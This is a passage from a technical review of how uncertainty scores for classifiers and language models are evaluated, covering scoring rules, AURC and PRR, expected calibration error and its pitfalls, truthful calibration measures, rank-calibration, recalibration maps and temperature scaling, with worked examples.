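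With three cases, the loss on the case accepted first counts in full when it is the only one accepted, by a half when two are accepted, and by a third when all three are, for a total weight of 1.83. The second case has a weight of 0.83 and the last 0.33. The best order therefore accepts the cases with the lowest expected loss first. If we substitute the model's beliefs for the unknown truth, the expected loss is the total uncertainty derived from the loss used in the task. The proof is sound, but this substitution could fail, since a confidently wrong model will put its cases in the wrong order under any rule.

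Hofman and colleagues tested the result on CoverType, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, with a random forest of 20 decision trees. They used the log, Brier and zero-one losses in turn as the task loss. The matching measure of total uncertainty worked best each time, most clearly for the zero-one loss. With only two classes, the choice of measure makes no difference, because all three rank cases by how close the average forecast is to one half. Differences were also minimal on a standard set of images, where the classifier usually split most of its probability between only a few classes.

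The results differed for tasks that rely on epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, Hofman and colleagues trained an image classifier on one dataset and tested whether its epistemic uncertainty was higher for images from other datasets. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of dataset and method, between 0.829 and 0.872. The Brier version was at most 0.013 behind, while the zero-one version ranged from 0.701 to 0.826. In active learning, where a model chooses which examples a person should label next, the zero-one version did best on every dataset in the main comparison. The researchers suggest this is because it selects examples on which the models disagree about the label, rather than those on which they disagree only about its probability.

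These experiments give good evidence that no single rule produces the best measure for every task, at least for classifiers of images and tables, but they included no language models. If the result carries over to language models, it supports only part of the case for G-NLL. Zero-one loss, which the rule behind G-NLL uses, suits a user who wants to avoid wrong answers. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally correct, so the matching measure would be one minus the probability of the most likely meaning. In the earlier example this is 0.1, whereas the same calculation over wordings gives 0.5.

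Scores can also be derived from rules other than these three. Gruber derives uncertainty estimates for language models from kernel scores, which are proper scoring rules based on the similarity between outcomes. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and meets a technical condition, the entropy of a kernel score is one minus the average similarity of two random answers. This is the degree-matrix score, a graph score that began as a heuristic. It can therefore also be derived from a proper scoring rule, but the derivation doesn't change how well it detects wrong answers.

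### Why distributions over probabilities are hard to grade

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) found that scoring rules can't be used in the usual way to reward honest second-order distributions and so teach a model to report its epistemic uncertainty directly.

The obstacle is that each case has only one outcome. Suppose a rule gives a penalty $\ell(Q, y)$ for reporting the second-order distribution $Q$ when the outcome is $y$, coded 1 or 0. A forecaster whose plausible probabilities average $\bar\theta$ expects to pay

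$$\bar\theta\,\ell(Q, 1) + (1 - \bar\theta)\,\ell(Q, 0).$$

Only the average appears in this formula. One forecaster may be sure that a coin is fair, another may think every bias is equally plausible, and a third may know that the coin has two heads or two tails but not which. All three have an average probability of 0.5 for heads, so they expect the same penalty for any given report, and the same reports are best for all of them. Therefore, no rule can make honesty the only best policy for each of the three.

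Two tosses of the same coin would help distinguish forecasters who all give heads a probability of 1/2 on a single toss. The chance of two heads is 1/4 for the forecaster who is sure the coin is fair, 1/3 for the one who finds every bias equally plausible, and 1/2 for the one who expects either two heads or two tails and thinks them equally likely. But a test question usually has only one marked outcome, and different questions may have different underlying probabilities.

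Second-order distributions can still be meaningful. A forecaster can calculate one from a prior and data by Bayes' rule, and Hofman and colleagues do this partly because of criticism of networks trained to output such distributions directly. But we lack a way to check them against single outcomes. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that no procedure for evaluating them is broadly accepted yet, and covers only ordinary forecasts. It adds that the best decision under expected utility depends on a single distribution over outcomes, so systems with second-order beliefs usually average them before acting. Ordinary proper scoring rules can evaluate that average.

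## How are new scores usually tested, and what do those tests miss?

Most researchers test a new uncertainty score by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. In a survey of 159 papers, Liang and colleagues found 146 that tested scores against correctness, and 81 of those reported only ranking metrics. Calibration metrics such as expected calibration error (ECE) were the next most common. Only 15 papers in the survey's tables used a proper scoring rule. A score can rank answers perfectly even when its values are useless as probabilities, and it can get a perfect result on a calibration metric without separating right answers from wrong ones.

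### Measuring the benefit of withholding answers

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one and gives all these pairs equal weight. Several other ranking metrics instead follow a user who withholds the most uncertain answers. Coverage is the share of answers the user keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. Plotting risk against coverage gives a curve, and the area under it, AURC, is the average that Hofman and colleagues used for selective prediction, with each mistake counting as a loss of 1. Lower is better. *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) gives the calculation for $N$ answers sorted from least to most uncertain, where $e_l$ is 1 if answer $l$ is wrong and 0 if it is right:

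$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{j}\sum_{l=1}^{j} e_l.$$

Suppose two scores rank the same five answers, two of which are wrong. Score A ranks the wrong answers second and fifth, and score B ranks them third and fourth. The table shows the error rate among the answers the user keeps.

| Answers kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.297 |
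| Score B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.247 |
| Perfect ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.130 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 0.67, but B has the better AURC. Which is better in practice depends on how many answers the user withholds. If the user withholds only the most uncertain answer, A leaves one mistake among the other four and B leaves two. If the user keeps only two answers, A leaves one mistake and B leaves none.

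Some papers plot accuracy against the share of answers withheld. The area under that curve is one minus AURC, so it adds nothing new.

AURC also depends on how often the model is right. If a score ranks the answers at random, its AURC is on average just the error rate. A model that is wrong 10 per cent of the time therefore gets about 0.10 with a worthless score, which beats both A and B. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, avoids this by using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how far a score gets from a random ranking towards a perfect one:

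$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

With a random AURC of 0.40, the PRR is 0.38 for A and 0.57 for B.

Another weakness of AURC is that the left end of the curve is calculated from very few answers. With 1,000 answers, a mistake ranked first counts almost 11 times as much as one in the middle of the ranking. *The Cost of Reasoning* therefore also reports a variant, AUGRC, which divides the number of mistakes among the answers kept by the total number of answers instead of the number kept, so a mistake ranked first counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

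PRR can have the same problem, since it uses the same curve. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) mentions reports of artefacts when the calculation continues past 50 per cent rejection, and some researchers now stop at 30 or 50 per cent. PRR calculated this way can give a different result from AUROC. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) compared G-NLL, the score from greedy decoding, with a modified version on ten sets of tasks. The modified version had the better PRR on all ten, whether the calculation stopped at 30 or at 50 per cent, but the differences in AUROC were small and went in both directions. A score can therefore rank answers better by one measure without clearly doing so by another, and a paper that reports only AUROC does not show how well the score works on the answers a user would actually withhold.

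### What a ranking is good for

For some purposes, a ranking is enough. A team that can check 200 answers a day only has to know which 200 are the most doubtful. A ranking is also enough for picking the best of several candidate answers, as Kang and colleagues did with self-certainty.

*SpanUQ* (2026) ranks spans, short stretches of a longer text, by uncertainty, and tests the ranking against human annotators' judgments of whether each span was correct. Withholding the most uncertain 20 per cent of spans lowered the error rate among the rest from 18.6 to 10.5 per cent. The method wasn't trained on the annotators' judgments, so it can't have done well just by copying the errors of its training labels. But withholding also removed many correct spans. Out of every 100 spans, about 19 were wrong, and about 8 of those were among the 80 kept, so only about half of the 20 withheld spans contained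 a mistake.

A user who wants an error rate near 10 per cent can see from the same curve that this means keeping about 80 per cent of the spans. But the curve has to be built from marked answers, and it applies only to similar material. An entropy of 0.9 doesn't by itself indicate whether an answer is worth checking, and it may mean different things for different models.

A user who knows the probability that an answer is wrong can decide whether to check it by comparing costs. If checking an answer costs £1 and always catches a mistake, while an uncaught mistake costs £10, it's worth checking any answer with more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A ranking of the answers isn't enough to apply this rule, because it doesn't show which answers are above 10 per cent.

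A score can rank answers well without providing good probabilities, although good probabilities also provide a ranking. In the earlier example, the model gave 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 40 were right, and 50 with confidence 0.5, of which 20 were right. If it had stated 0.99 and 0.98 instead, the order and AUROC would be the same, but the Brier score would rise from 0.21 to 0.39. A user who trusted the new figures would check nothing and pay £400 for the 40 mistakes, when checking everything would have cost £100.

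Liang and colleagues note that some papers present ranking results as evidence of calibration. As the example shows, they can't be.

### Expected calibration error

ECE sorts the confidences into bins, usually of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $c_b$ and accuracy $a_b$, then

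$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|a_b - c_b|.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) resembles the calibration term of the Brier score, but it does not square the gap between confidence and accuracy. This makes it easy to interpret, since an ECE of 0.10 means that the two differ by ten percentage points on average. Two common variants are maximum calibration error, which reports only the worst bin, and adaptive calibration error, which gives every bin the same number of answers.

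In the 100-answer example, the model is overconfident by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.6, its overall accuracy, the ECE would be 0.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one half, 0.5 for the other | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 |

ECE puts the constant forecast first, although it has no resolution, while the Brier score puts it last.

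Researchers can produce constant forecasts by accident. If they recalibrate a score that is unrelated to correctness, the best the recalibration method can do is assign every answer roughly the model's overall accuracy, and they can then report an ECE close to zero.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and coarse bins can hide errors. Suppose half the answers have confidence 0.9 and are right 80 per cent of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.6 and are right 70 per cent of the time. With two bins of equal width, both groups fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is 0. With five, the groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.10.

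With fine bins, the expected ECE is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster reports the exact probability each time and another always reports 0.5. For 1,000 questions, their expected ECEs are roughly as follows.

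| Bins | True probabilities | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of equal width | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 150 of equal width | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One for each distinct confidence | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The perfect forecaster does worse than the constant forecast in every row. With one bin per answer, the accuracy in a bin can only be 0 or 1, so a forecast of 0.6 is always off by at least 0.4. Larger bins average out some of this noise, but the constant forecast averages out more because it puts all 1,000 answers into one bin.

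In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared many versions of a small image classifier, measuring ECE with 5 bins and then with 2,000. The relationship between ECE and the quality of the predictions reversed, so the number of bins alone could determine whether the better classifiers appeared better or worse calibrated. Although these classifiers used a fixed list of labels, the same arithmetic applies to confidences attached to a language model's answers, and test sets for language models are often small.

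### When misreporting lowers the error

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, gave this problem a general definition. A forecaster predicts a series of yes-or-no events one at a time and sees each outcome before making the next forecast. The truthful forecaster always reports the actual probability of the next event, given everything that has happened so far. A calibration measure is $(\alpha, \beta)$-truthful if, for every possible process behind the events,

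$$\text{expected error of the truthful forecaster} \le \alpha \times \text{lowest expected error of any forecaster} + \beta.$$

A measure is perfectly truthful when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, meaning no forecaster can expect a better score than by reporting truthfully. Proper scoring rules have this property by design, but most calibration measures are far from having it.

To see why, suppose the events come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, then an event that never happens, then one that always happens. The truthful forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 100 blocks, the coin will rarely land heads exactly 50 times, so the truthful forecaster ends up with a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster can avoid even that:

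- If the coin lands heads, they forecast 0.5 for the next event, though they know it won't happen.
- If it lands tails, they forecast 0 for the next event and then 0.5 for the last one, though they know it will happen.

Every block now has two forecasts of 0.5, and exactly one of those two events happens. The calibration error is zero, but the Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167 because the forecasts leave out available information in every block.

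Haghtalab and colleagues address this by computing the error on a random subset of the events. The forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count, so it gains little from cancelling them. They also use smoothly varying weights instead of bins, and prove that with both changes, a truthful forecaster's expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) look for a measure whose low error guarantees that people who act on the forecasts do nearly as well as if they had known the overall frequency and always acted on that. They prove that no measure can give this guarantee, assign a small error to correct forecasts of fair coin tosses, and be close to truthful for every sequence of events. The conflict largely disappears if a little random noise is added to each event's probability, which rules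 out the contrived sequences used in the proof.

Tests of uncertainty scores are simpler, because the model produces all its confidences before anyone marks the answers. Nobody can cancel past errors, but pooling still works. Hartline and colleagues prove that pooling any set of confidences, by replacing each one with the set's average, never raises the ECE or the other standard calibration measures, whatever the outcomes. When all the answers share a bin, ECE counts only the net error, because overconfidence on some answers offsets underconfidence on others.

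Researchers who choose a prompt, a temperature or a recalibration method by its ECE will tend to pick one that lowers ECE, even if it does so by discarding information.

### A perfectly truthful measure

Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure for this simpler setting, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). For $T$ answers with confidences $r_t$ and outcomes $y_t$, the calculation is:

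1. Draw a boundary $q$ at random between 0 and 1, and split the answers into those with confidence below $q$ and the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, add up the differences $r_t - y_t$ and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by $T^2$, and average over all values of $q$.

In the 100-answer example, the confidences add up to 45 in one group, where 40 answers are right, and to 25 in the other, where 20 are right. Each total is 5 too high. The boundary has a 0.4 probability of falling between 0.5 and 0.9, which separates the groups, and the squared differences then add up to $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$. Otherwise, all the answers share a bin and the squared difference is $10^2 = 100$. The weighted average is 80, and dividing it by $100^2$ gives an ATB of 0.008.

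The guarantee follows from an identity. If answer $t$ is right with true probability $p_t$, and the outcomes are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ATB}(r, y)] = \text{ATB}(r, p) + \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t).$$

$\text{ATB}(r,p)$ is the same calculation with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes. It is never negative, and it is zero for honest forecasts. The last term comes from chance alone. The forecaster can't affect it, because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances, however they are grouped. A binned calibration error with ordinary squares divides each bin's total by the bin's size, so each additional bin adds noise and a forecaster can score better by using fewer bins. Leaving out that division removes the incentive. The identity holds for any binning that doesn't depend on the outcomes. Hartline and colleagues chose a random boundary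 so that the measure would also detect every kind of miscalibration, given enough data, and would change only slightly when the confidences change slightly.

The independence assumption may fail for a test set with several questions about the same document, where one misreading can make several answers wrong. When Hartline and colleagues wrote, it was still an open question whether a perfectly truthful calibration measure exists for forecasts made one at a time.

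Truthfulness ensures that no forecast beats the truth, but it doesn't put the other forecasts in a useful order. Suppose that 0.8 and 0.4 are the true probabilities in the 100-answer example, and that someone draws 100 new questions, each equally likely to come from either group. The expected results are:

| Forecast | ECE | ATB | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 (the truth) | 0.05 | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
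| 0.6 for every answer | 0.04 | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.21 |

ECE ranks the constant forecast above the true probabilities, and ATB corrects this. But ATB still ranks the constant forecast well ahead of the informative, slightly overconfident one. It also gives the true probabilities only a tiny advantage over the constant forecast. The gap between their scores, 0.0020 and 0.0024, is the resolution, 0.04, divided by the number of questions. With 10,000 questions it would be 0.000004, while the gap in the Brier score would still be 0.04. The ATB gap shrinks because ATB measures only calibration, and any such measure has to approach zero for every calibrated forecast as the data grow.

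Lu and colleagues extended the approach to questions with more than two possible answers. They proved that a truthful measure never gives a larger expected error to the more informative of two calibrated forecasts. In their experiments, the truthful measures showed the same trend with 5 bins as with 2,000.

Lu and colleagues also found that even a truthful measure for yes-or-no events stops being truthful if the forecaster chooses which answer to give, as a language model does, because that choice changes the event. The chance term $p(1-p)$ is small both for answers that are almost certainly right and for answers that are almost certainly wrong. In the extreme case, a model that gave absurd answers to every question with a confidence of 0 would have a calibration error and a Brier score of zero. Lu and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding the error rate divided by the number of questions.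 This addition is very small, but it is enough because the chance term it has to outweigh is also very small.

### Calibration error beside a proper score

A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a user can take the stated confidences at face value. The forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 have a Brier score of 0.21, as would perfectly calibrated forecasts with a resolution of 0.03 on the same answers. Calibration error is zero for the perfectly calibrated forecasts and above zero for the others.

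Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that every benchmark result should come with a calibration score. They looked at the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures, though OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report had included some. Adding a calibration score would take little extra work for multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests, which already mark each answer as right or wrong and only need a confidence for each answer.

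But accuracy and ECE together are still not enough. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense motivate their proposal with two models that are both right 90 per cent of the time, only one of which assigns low confidence to its mistakes. The difference between these models is mostly resolution, though they call it calibration. Suppose one model assigns 0.9 confidence to each of 100 answers. The other assigns 1.0 to 80 answers, all of them right, and 0.5 to the other 20, half of them right. Both have an accuracy of 90 per cent and an ECE of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.05, and their AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.94.

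## How can a score that is not a probability be graded by a proper scoring rule?

An entropy of 1.3 nats is not a probability, so it can't go into the Brier formula. Rescaling entropies to lie between 0 and 1 lets the formula accept them but doesn't turn them into probabilities. Suppose a model answers a question five times and the answers split three to two between two meanings, for an entropy of 0.67 nats. Dividing by log 5, the highest entropy five answers can have, gives 0.42. Dividing by the highest entropy in the test set, say 0.95, gives 0.71. Neither figure depends on how often the model is wrong when its answers split three to two.

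Some researchers grade rescaled scores anyway. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) applies "a monotonic normalization" to semantic entropies, treats the results as probabilities that the answer is wrong, and reports the expected calibration error (ECE). On a set of school mathematics problems, the ECEs range from 0.81 to 0.93. Forecasting 0.5 for every answer would give an ECE of at most 0.5, so these figures probably reflect the choice of scale more than any property of the models.

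The rescaling also affects Taparia and colleagues' conclusion that the model is often underconfident. Among the trivia questions with the lowest uncertainty, 17 per cent of the answers were wrong and the ECE was 0.635. An ECE that high is possible only if the rescaled scores in this group averaged at least 0.46, even though these were the least uncertain questions. Those scores came from the normalisation and were not probabilities the model had stated.

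### Fitting a map from scores to probabilities

To turn a score into a probability, we need to know how often answers with that score are right, and this takes marked answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Mark a set of answers right or wrong, and split it at random into a calibration part and a test part.
2. On the calibration part, fit a map from the uncertainty score to the probability of being right.
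3. Apply the map, unchanged, to the scores in the test part, and compute the Brier and log scores of the resulting confidences.
4. Compare them with the scores of a forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall share of right answers.

Two kinds of map are common. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, assumes an S-shaped curve. For an uncertainty score $u$, the confidence is

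$$r(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a + bu}},$$

and the fit chooses the two numbers $a$ and $b$ that minimise the log score on the calibration part. Monotone regression, also called isotonic regression, assumes only that confidence never rises as uncertainty rises. An algorithm called pool-adjacent-violators computes it. The algorithm sorts the answers from least to most uncertain and gives each a confidence of 1 or 0 according to its mark. Wherever the confidence rises from one group to the next, it merges the two groups and gives them their average, and it repeats this until no rises remain. Five answers marked right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong end up with confidences of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

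Monotone regression can produce confidences of exactly 0 or 1. The log score then becomes infinite if even one test answer with confidence 0 is correct or one with confidence 1 is wrong. Limiting confidences to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 avoids this, but the log score then depends partly on the limits.

For the comparison in step 4, forecasters use a skill score. If $B$ is the Brier score and $\bar a$ the share of right answers,

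$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{\bar a(1-\bar a)}.$$

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one that always states the base rate has a skill of 0, and a worse one has negative skill. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, use this measure to grade confidences attached to single lines and tokens of AI-written code. They collected minimal repairs for programs that failed their tests, and predicted which lines each repair would change. Probes on a small model's hidden states reached a skill of about 0.2, which means their Brier score was about a fifth lower than that of the base-rate forecast.

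### Two scores with the same AUROC

Suppose a model gives 120 answers, of which 72 are right. The base rate is 0.6, and always stating it gives a Brier score of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Two uncertainty scores each take only two values:

- Score A is low for 60 answers, of which 48 are right, and high for the other 60, of which 24 are right.
- Score B is high for 20 answers, all of them wrong, and low for the other 100, of which 72 are right.

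To leave sampling error aside for now, assume that a large calibration set has the same frequencies. The map then turns the values of A into confidences of 0.8 and 0.4, and those of B into 0.72 and 0. The Brier scores are

$$\text{A: } \tfrac{60}{120}(0.8 \times 0.2) + \tfrac{60}{120}(0.4 \times 0.6) = 0.200, \qquad \text{B: } \tfrac{100}{120}(0.72 \times 0.28) + \tfrac{20}{120}(0) = 0.168.$$

| | Score A | Score B | Always 0.6 |
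|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.500 |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.240 |
| Brier skill | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Log score | 0.587 | 0.494 | 0.673 |

If we pair every wrong answer with every right one, A ranks the wrong answer as more uncertain in 50 per cent of the pairs and ties in 42 per cent, while B does so in 42 per cent and ties in 58 per cent. Counting ties as half, both scores have an AUROC of 0.708. The Brier score favours B because its 20 flagged answers are certain to be wrong, so they incur no penalty.

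A is still better for some users. Someone who accepts only answers with at least a 75 per cent chance of being right gets 60 answers from A and none from B. The Brier score averages over all such thresholds, and B does better on that average.

The lowest Brier score any monotone map can achieve on these answers is 0.200 for A and 0.168 for B. This minimum depends only on how the score orders and groups the answers, so A's is 0.200 whether its two values are 0.3 and 1.3 nats or 2 and 900. Subtracting the minimum from the base-rate score of 0.24 gives the resolution, which is 0.040 for A and 0.072 for B. The minimum therefore measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

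For a score with many values, pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) finds this minimum. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) proves that the same map is the best monotone map under every other regular proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes, so researchers don't have to choose a rule before fitting the map. This guarantee holds only for the answers used in the fit. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) fits such a map to the true labels of a speaker-recognition test and uses it as an ideal reference for real calibration methods. The paper notes that a map fitted to separate development data would not be optimal on the test.

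Researchers who fit the map from scores to probabilities on the test answers should present the result as a best case, because it overstates the map's skill. If 120 answers all have different scores that are unrelated to correctness, the fitted map has an average skill of about 0.04 on those answers, although its true skill is at most zero.

In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) recalibrated uncertainty scores for 12 open models that answer questions about images. They pooled up to 60 marked answers from each benchmark. For each model and score, they sorted these answers into eight equal bins and used monotone regression to map the score to a probability. After recalibration, every score had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, the same as a constant forecast of the error rate. The Brier score still differed between scores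 and ranked them as AUROC did.

The test data in this study weren't entirely unseen. Seifi and colleagues applied the maps to the full evaluation sets, and one of these has only 60 questions, so the calibration sample apparently included all of it. The effect on the results is probably small, because all the benchmarks share one map of eight bins.

### Rank-calibration

The main alternative to recalibration is rank-calibration, which needs no probabilities. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, start from the principle that higher uncertainty should go with lower correctness on average. Let $U$ be the uncertainty score of a random answer, and let $\text{reg}(u)$ be the average correctness of answers with score $u$. The score is rank-calibrated if, for every value $u$,

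$$P(U \le u) = P\big(\text{reg}(U) \ge \text{reg}(u)\big).$$

An answer among the 10 per cent with the lowest uncertainty should be among the 10 per cent with the highest expected correctness. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average absolute difference between these two percentile ranks.

Huang and colleagues estimate the rank-calibration error (RCE) by sorting the answers by uncertainty into bins of equal size. For each bin, they compute the share of other bins with uncertainty at least as low and the share with average correctness at least as high. The estimate is the average gap between these two shares. Suppose five bins, from least to most uncertain, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The second and third bins are in the wrong order, so each has a gap of 0.25, and the other three have none. The RCE is $0.5/5 = 0.1$.

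The method works with scores on any scale. It also works when correctness is a matter of degree, such as word overlap with a reference answer, so it needs no cut-off between right and wrong. In tests on Llama-2-chat measuring correctness by word overlap, the results varied widely between question sets. On questions about a supplied passage, the answer's negative log-probability had an RCE of 0.053 and semantic entropy had 0.210. On a set of questions without passages, negative log-probability had 0.211 and semantic entropy had 0.069.

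The RCE is closely related to monotone recalibration. Huang and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, a strictly decreasing map can turn a score with an RCE of zero into a perfectly calibrated confidence. A large RCE is therefore a sign that no such map will fit well.

But using only ranks discards the size of the differences. If the five bins had accuracies of 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.58, the RCE would still be 0.1, although the score would hardly help anyone decide which answers to trust. In the 120-answer example, A and B both have an RCE of zero because accuracy falls as uncertainty rises for both, even though B has nearly twice the resolution. The RCE also doesn't measure whether stated confidences are accurate. Huang and colleagues prove that a confidence measure can have any combination of RCE and ECE values between 0 and 0.5.

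An RCE estimate from finite data can also be too low. By definition, a score with continuous values unrelated to correctness has an RCE of one half. But in a finite sample, the bins' accuracies differ by chance and fall in a random order, so the estimate averages only about a third. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly analysed the estimate's statistical properties.

### Adjusting the temperature

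Some scores are already between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. If seven of ten sampled answers have the same meaning, the model's semantic confidence in that meaning is 0.7. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) change how the model samples to try to make this confidence match the chance that the answer is right.

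They adjusted the temperature $\tau$, a number that divides the network's raw outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the next-token distribution, so the sampled answers vary more and the largest share tends to fall. For each model and question set, they fitted one temperature on the tokens of about 60,000 reference answers, using either the log score or a variant that penalises confident wrong predictions. They chose the remaining settings on 2,000 further questions and tested on another 2,000.

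The table gives the adaptive calibration error (ECE with equally filled bins) for semantic confidence based on the share of samples. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test the model's factual knowledge, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer.

| Model and question set | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
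| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |

Fitting the temperature greatly reduced the error on the knowledge questions but not on SQuAD, where the models were right about 95 per cent of the time and already had small errors. More flexible methods did worse. For Llama on Natural Questions, a network that set a separate temperature for each token had an error of 0.149, compared with 0.057 for a single temperature. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the flexible method fits filler words, which are frequent but carry little meaning.

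Unlike recalibration with a strictly monotone map, temperature scaling can change AUROC, because a new temperature produces new samples. For Qwen on SQuAD, AUROC was 0.534 at temperature 1, 0.618 at 0.5 and 0.726 at the fitted temperature, even though calibration got slightly worse. The new samples can also change which answer the researchers mark, because they take that answer from the largest group. The forecasts in different columns of the table are therefore not for exactly the same outcomes.

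Like ECE, the calibration error can also be low when forecasts are uninformative. Lamb and colleagues chose their settings by Brier score because choosing by calibration alone can favour degenerate solutions.

By the paper's formula, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes sampled answers agree more, which should worsen overconfidence, but the reported errors fell. The experiments may have multiplied by the temperature where the formula divides by it, which would explain the drop. If so, a true temperature of 0.5 would probably have done even worse than the table suggests, and the case for fitting the temperature would be stronger.

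### Small calibration sets and new questions

Recalibration needs marked answers, and a small set of them gives an inaccurate map. If the map assigns one confidence to each group of answers, and $n$ calibration answers fall into groups with true accuracies $a_g$, sampling error adds approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_g a_g(1-a_g)$$

to the expected Brier score on new answers. For score A, the sum is $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$. With 20 calibration answers, the Brier score rises from 0.20 to about 0.22, which wipes out half of A's advantage over the base rate. With 200, the cost is only 0.002.

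Using more groups increases the estimation error. With $n$ calibration answers, eight groups with accuracies near one half add an error of about $2/n$, or 0.033 when $n = 60$. A logistic map has only two numbers to fit, so it is usually safer when data are scarce. But if the true relationship isn't S-shaped, the logistic map will stay wrong however many answers we mark.

A good map can also fail on new questions. Suppose we fit score A's map as before, then move to harder questions, where the two groups are right 60 and 20 per cent of the time. The confidences of 0.8 and 0.4 are now both too high by 0.2. The Brier score is 0.24, the same as a forecaster would get by always stating the new base rate of 0.4, so the skill has fallen from 0.17 to zero, while AUROC is still 0.708.

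The choice of base rate matters here too. The forecaster who states 0.4 is using information about the new questions that the map lacks. The map has a skill of 0.14 against a forecaster who still states the old rate of 0.6, which now scores 0.28. A report of skill should therefore give the source of the base rate.

Seifi and colleagues ran into this problem with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. They flagged doubtful answers using one threshold per model, fitted on the pooled benchmarks. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the decisions were correct for only 64.3 per cent of answers on average, although P(True) had an AUROC of 0.77. Flagging nothing would have been correct for 84.9 per cent, the models' average accuracy. Gros and Devanbu found that the ranking from a probe trained only on code carried over to ordinary text better than its probabilities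 did, since the probe showed some signs of detecting errors there, but only when they fitted a new map for the text.

### Grading the score together with the map

One objection to this procedure is that it grades the uncertainty score and the map together. A poor result may come from a poor map, and a flexible map may compensate for a poor uncertainty score.

Researchers can limit the problem by using the same kind of map and the same calibration answers for every score they compare. They can also report two results on the test answers, one with the map fitted on the calibration answers and one with the best monotone map fitted on the test answers themselves. If the Brier score is 0.22 with the first map and 0.20 with the second, the gap of 0.02 comes from the first map, apart from the slight optimism of fitting on the test answers. If both are 0.22, no other monotone map would improve the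 result on those answers.

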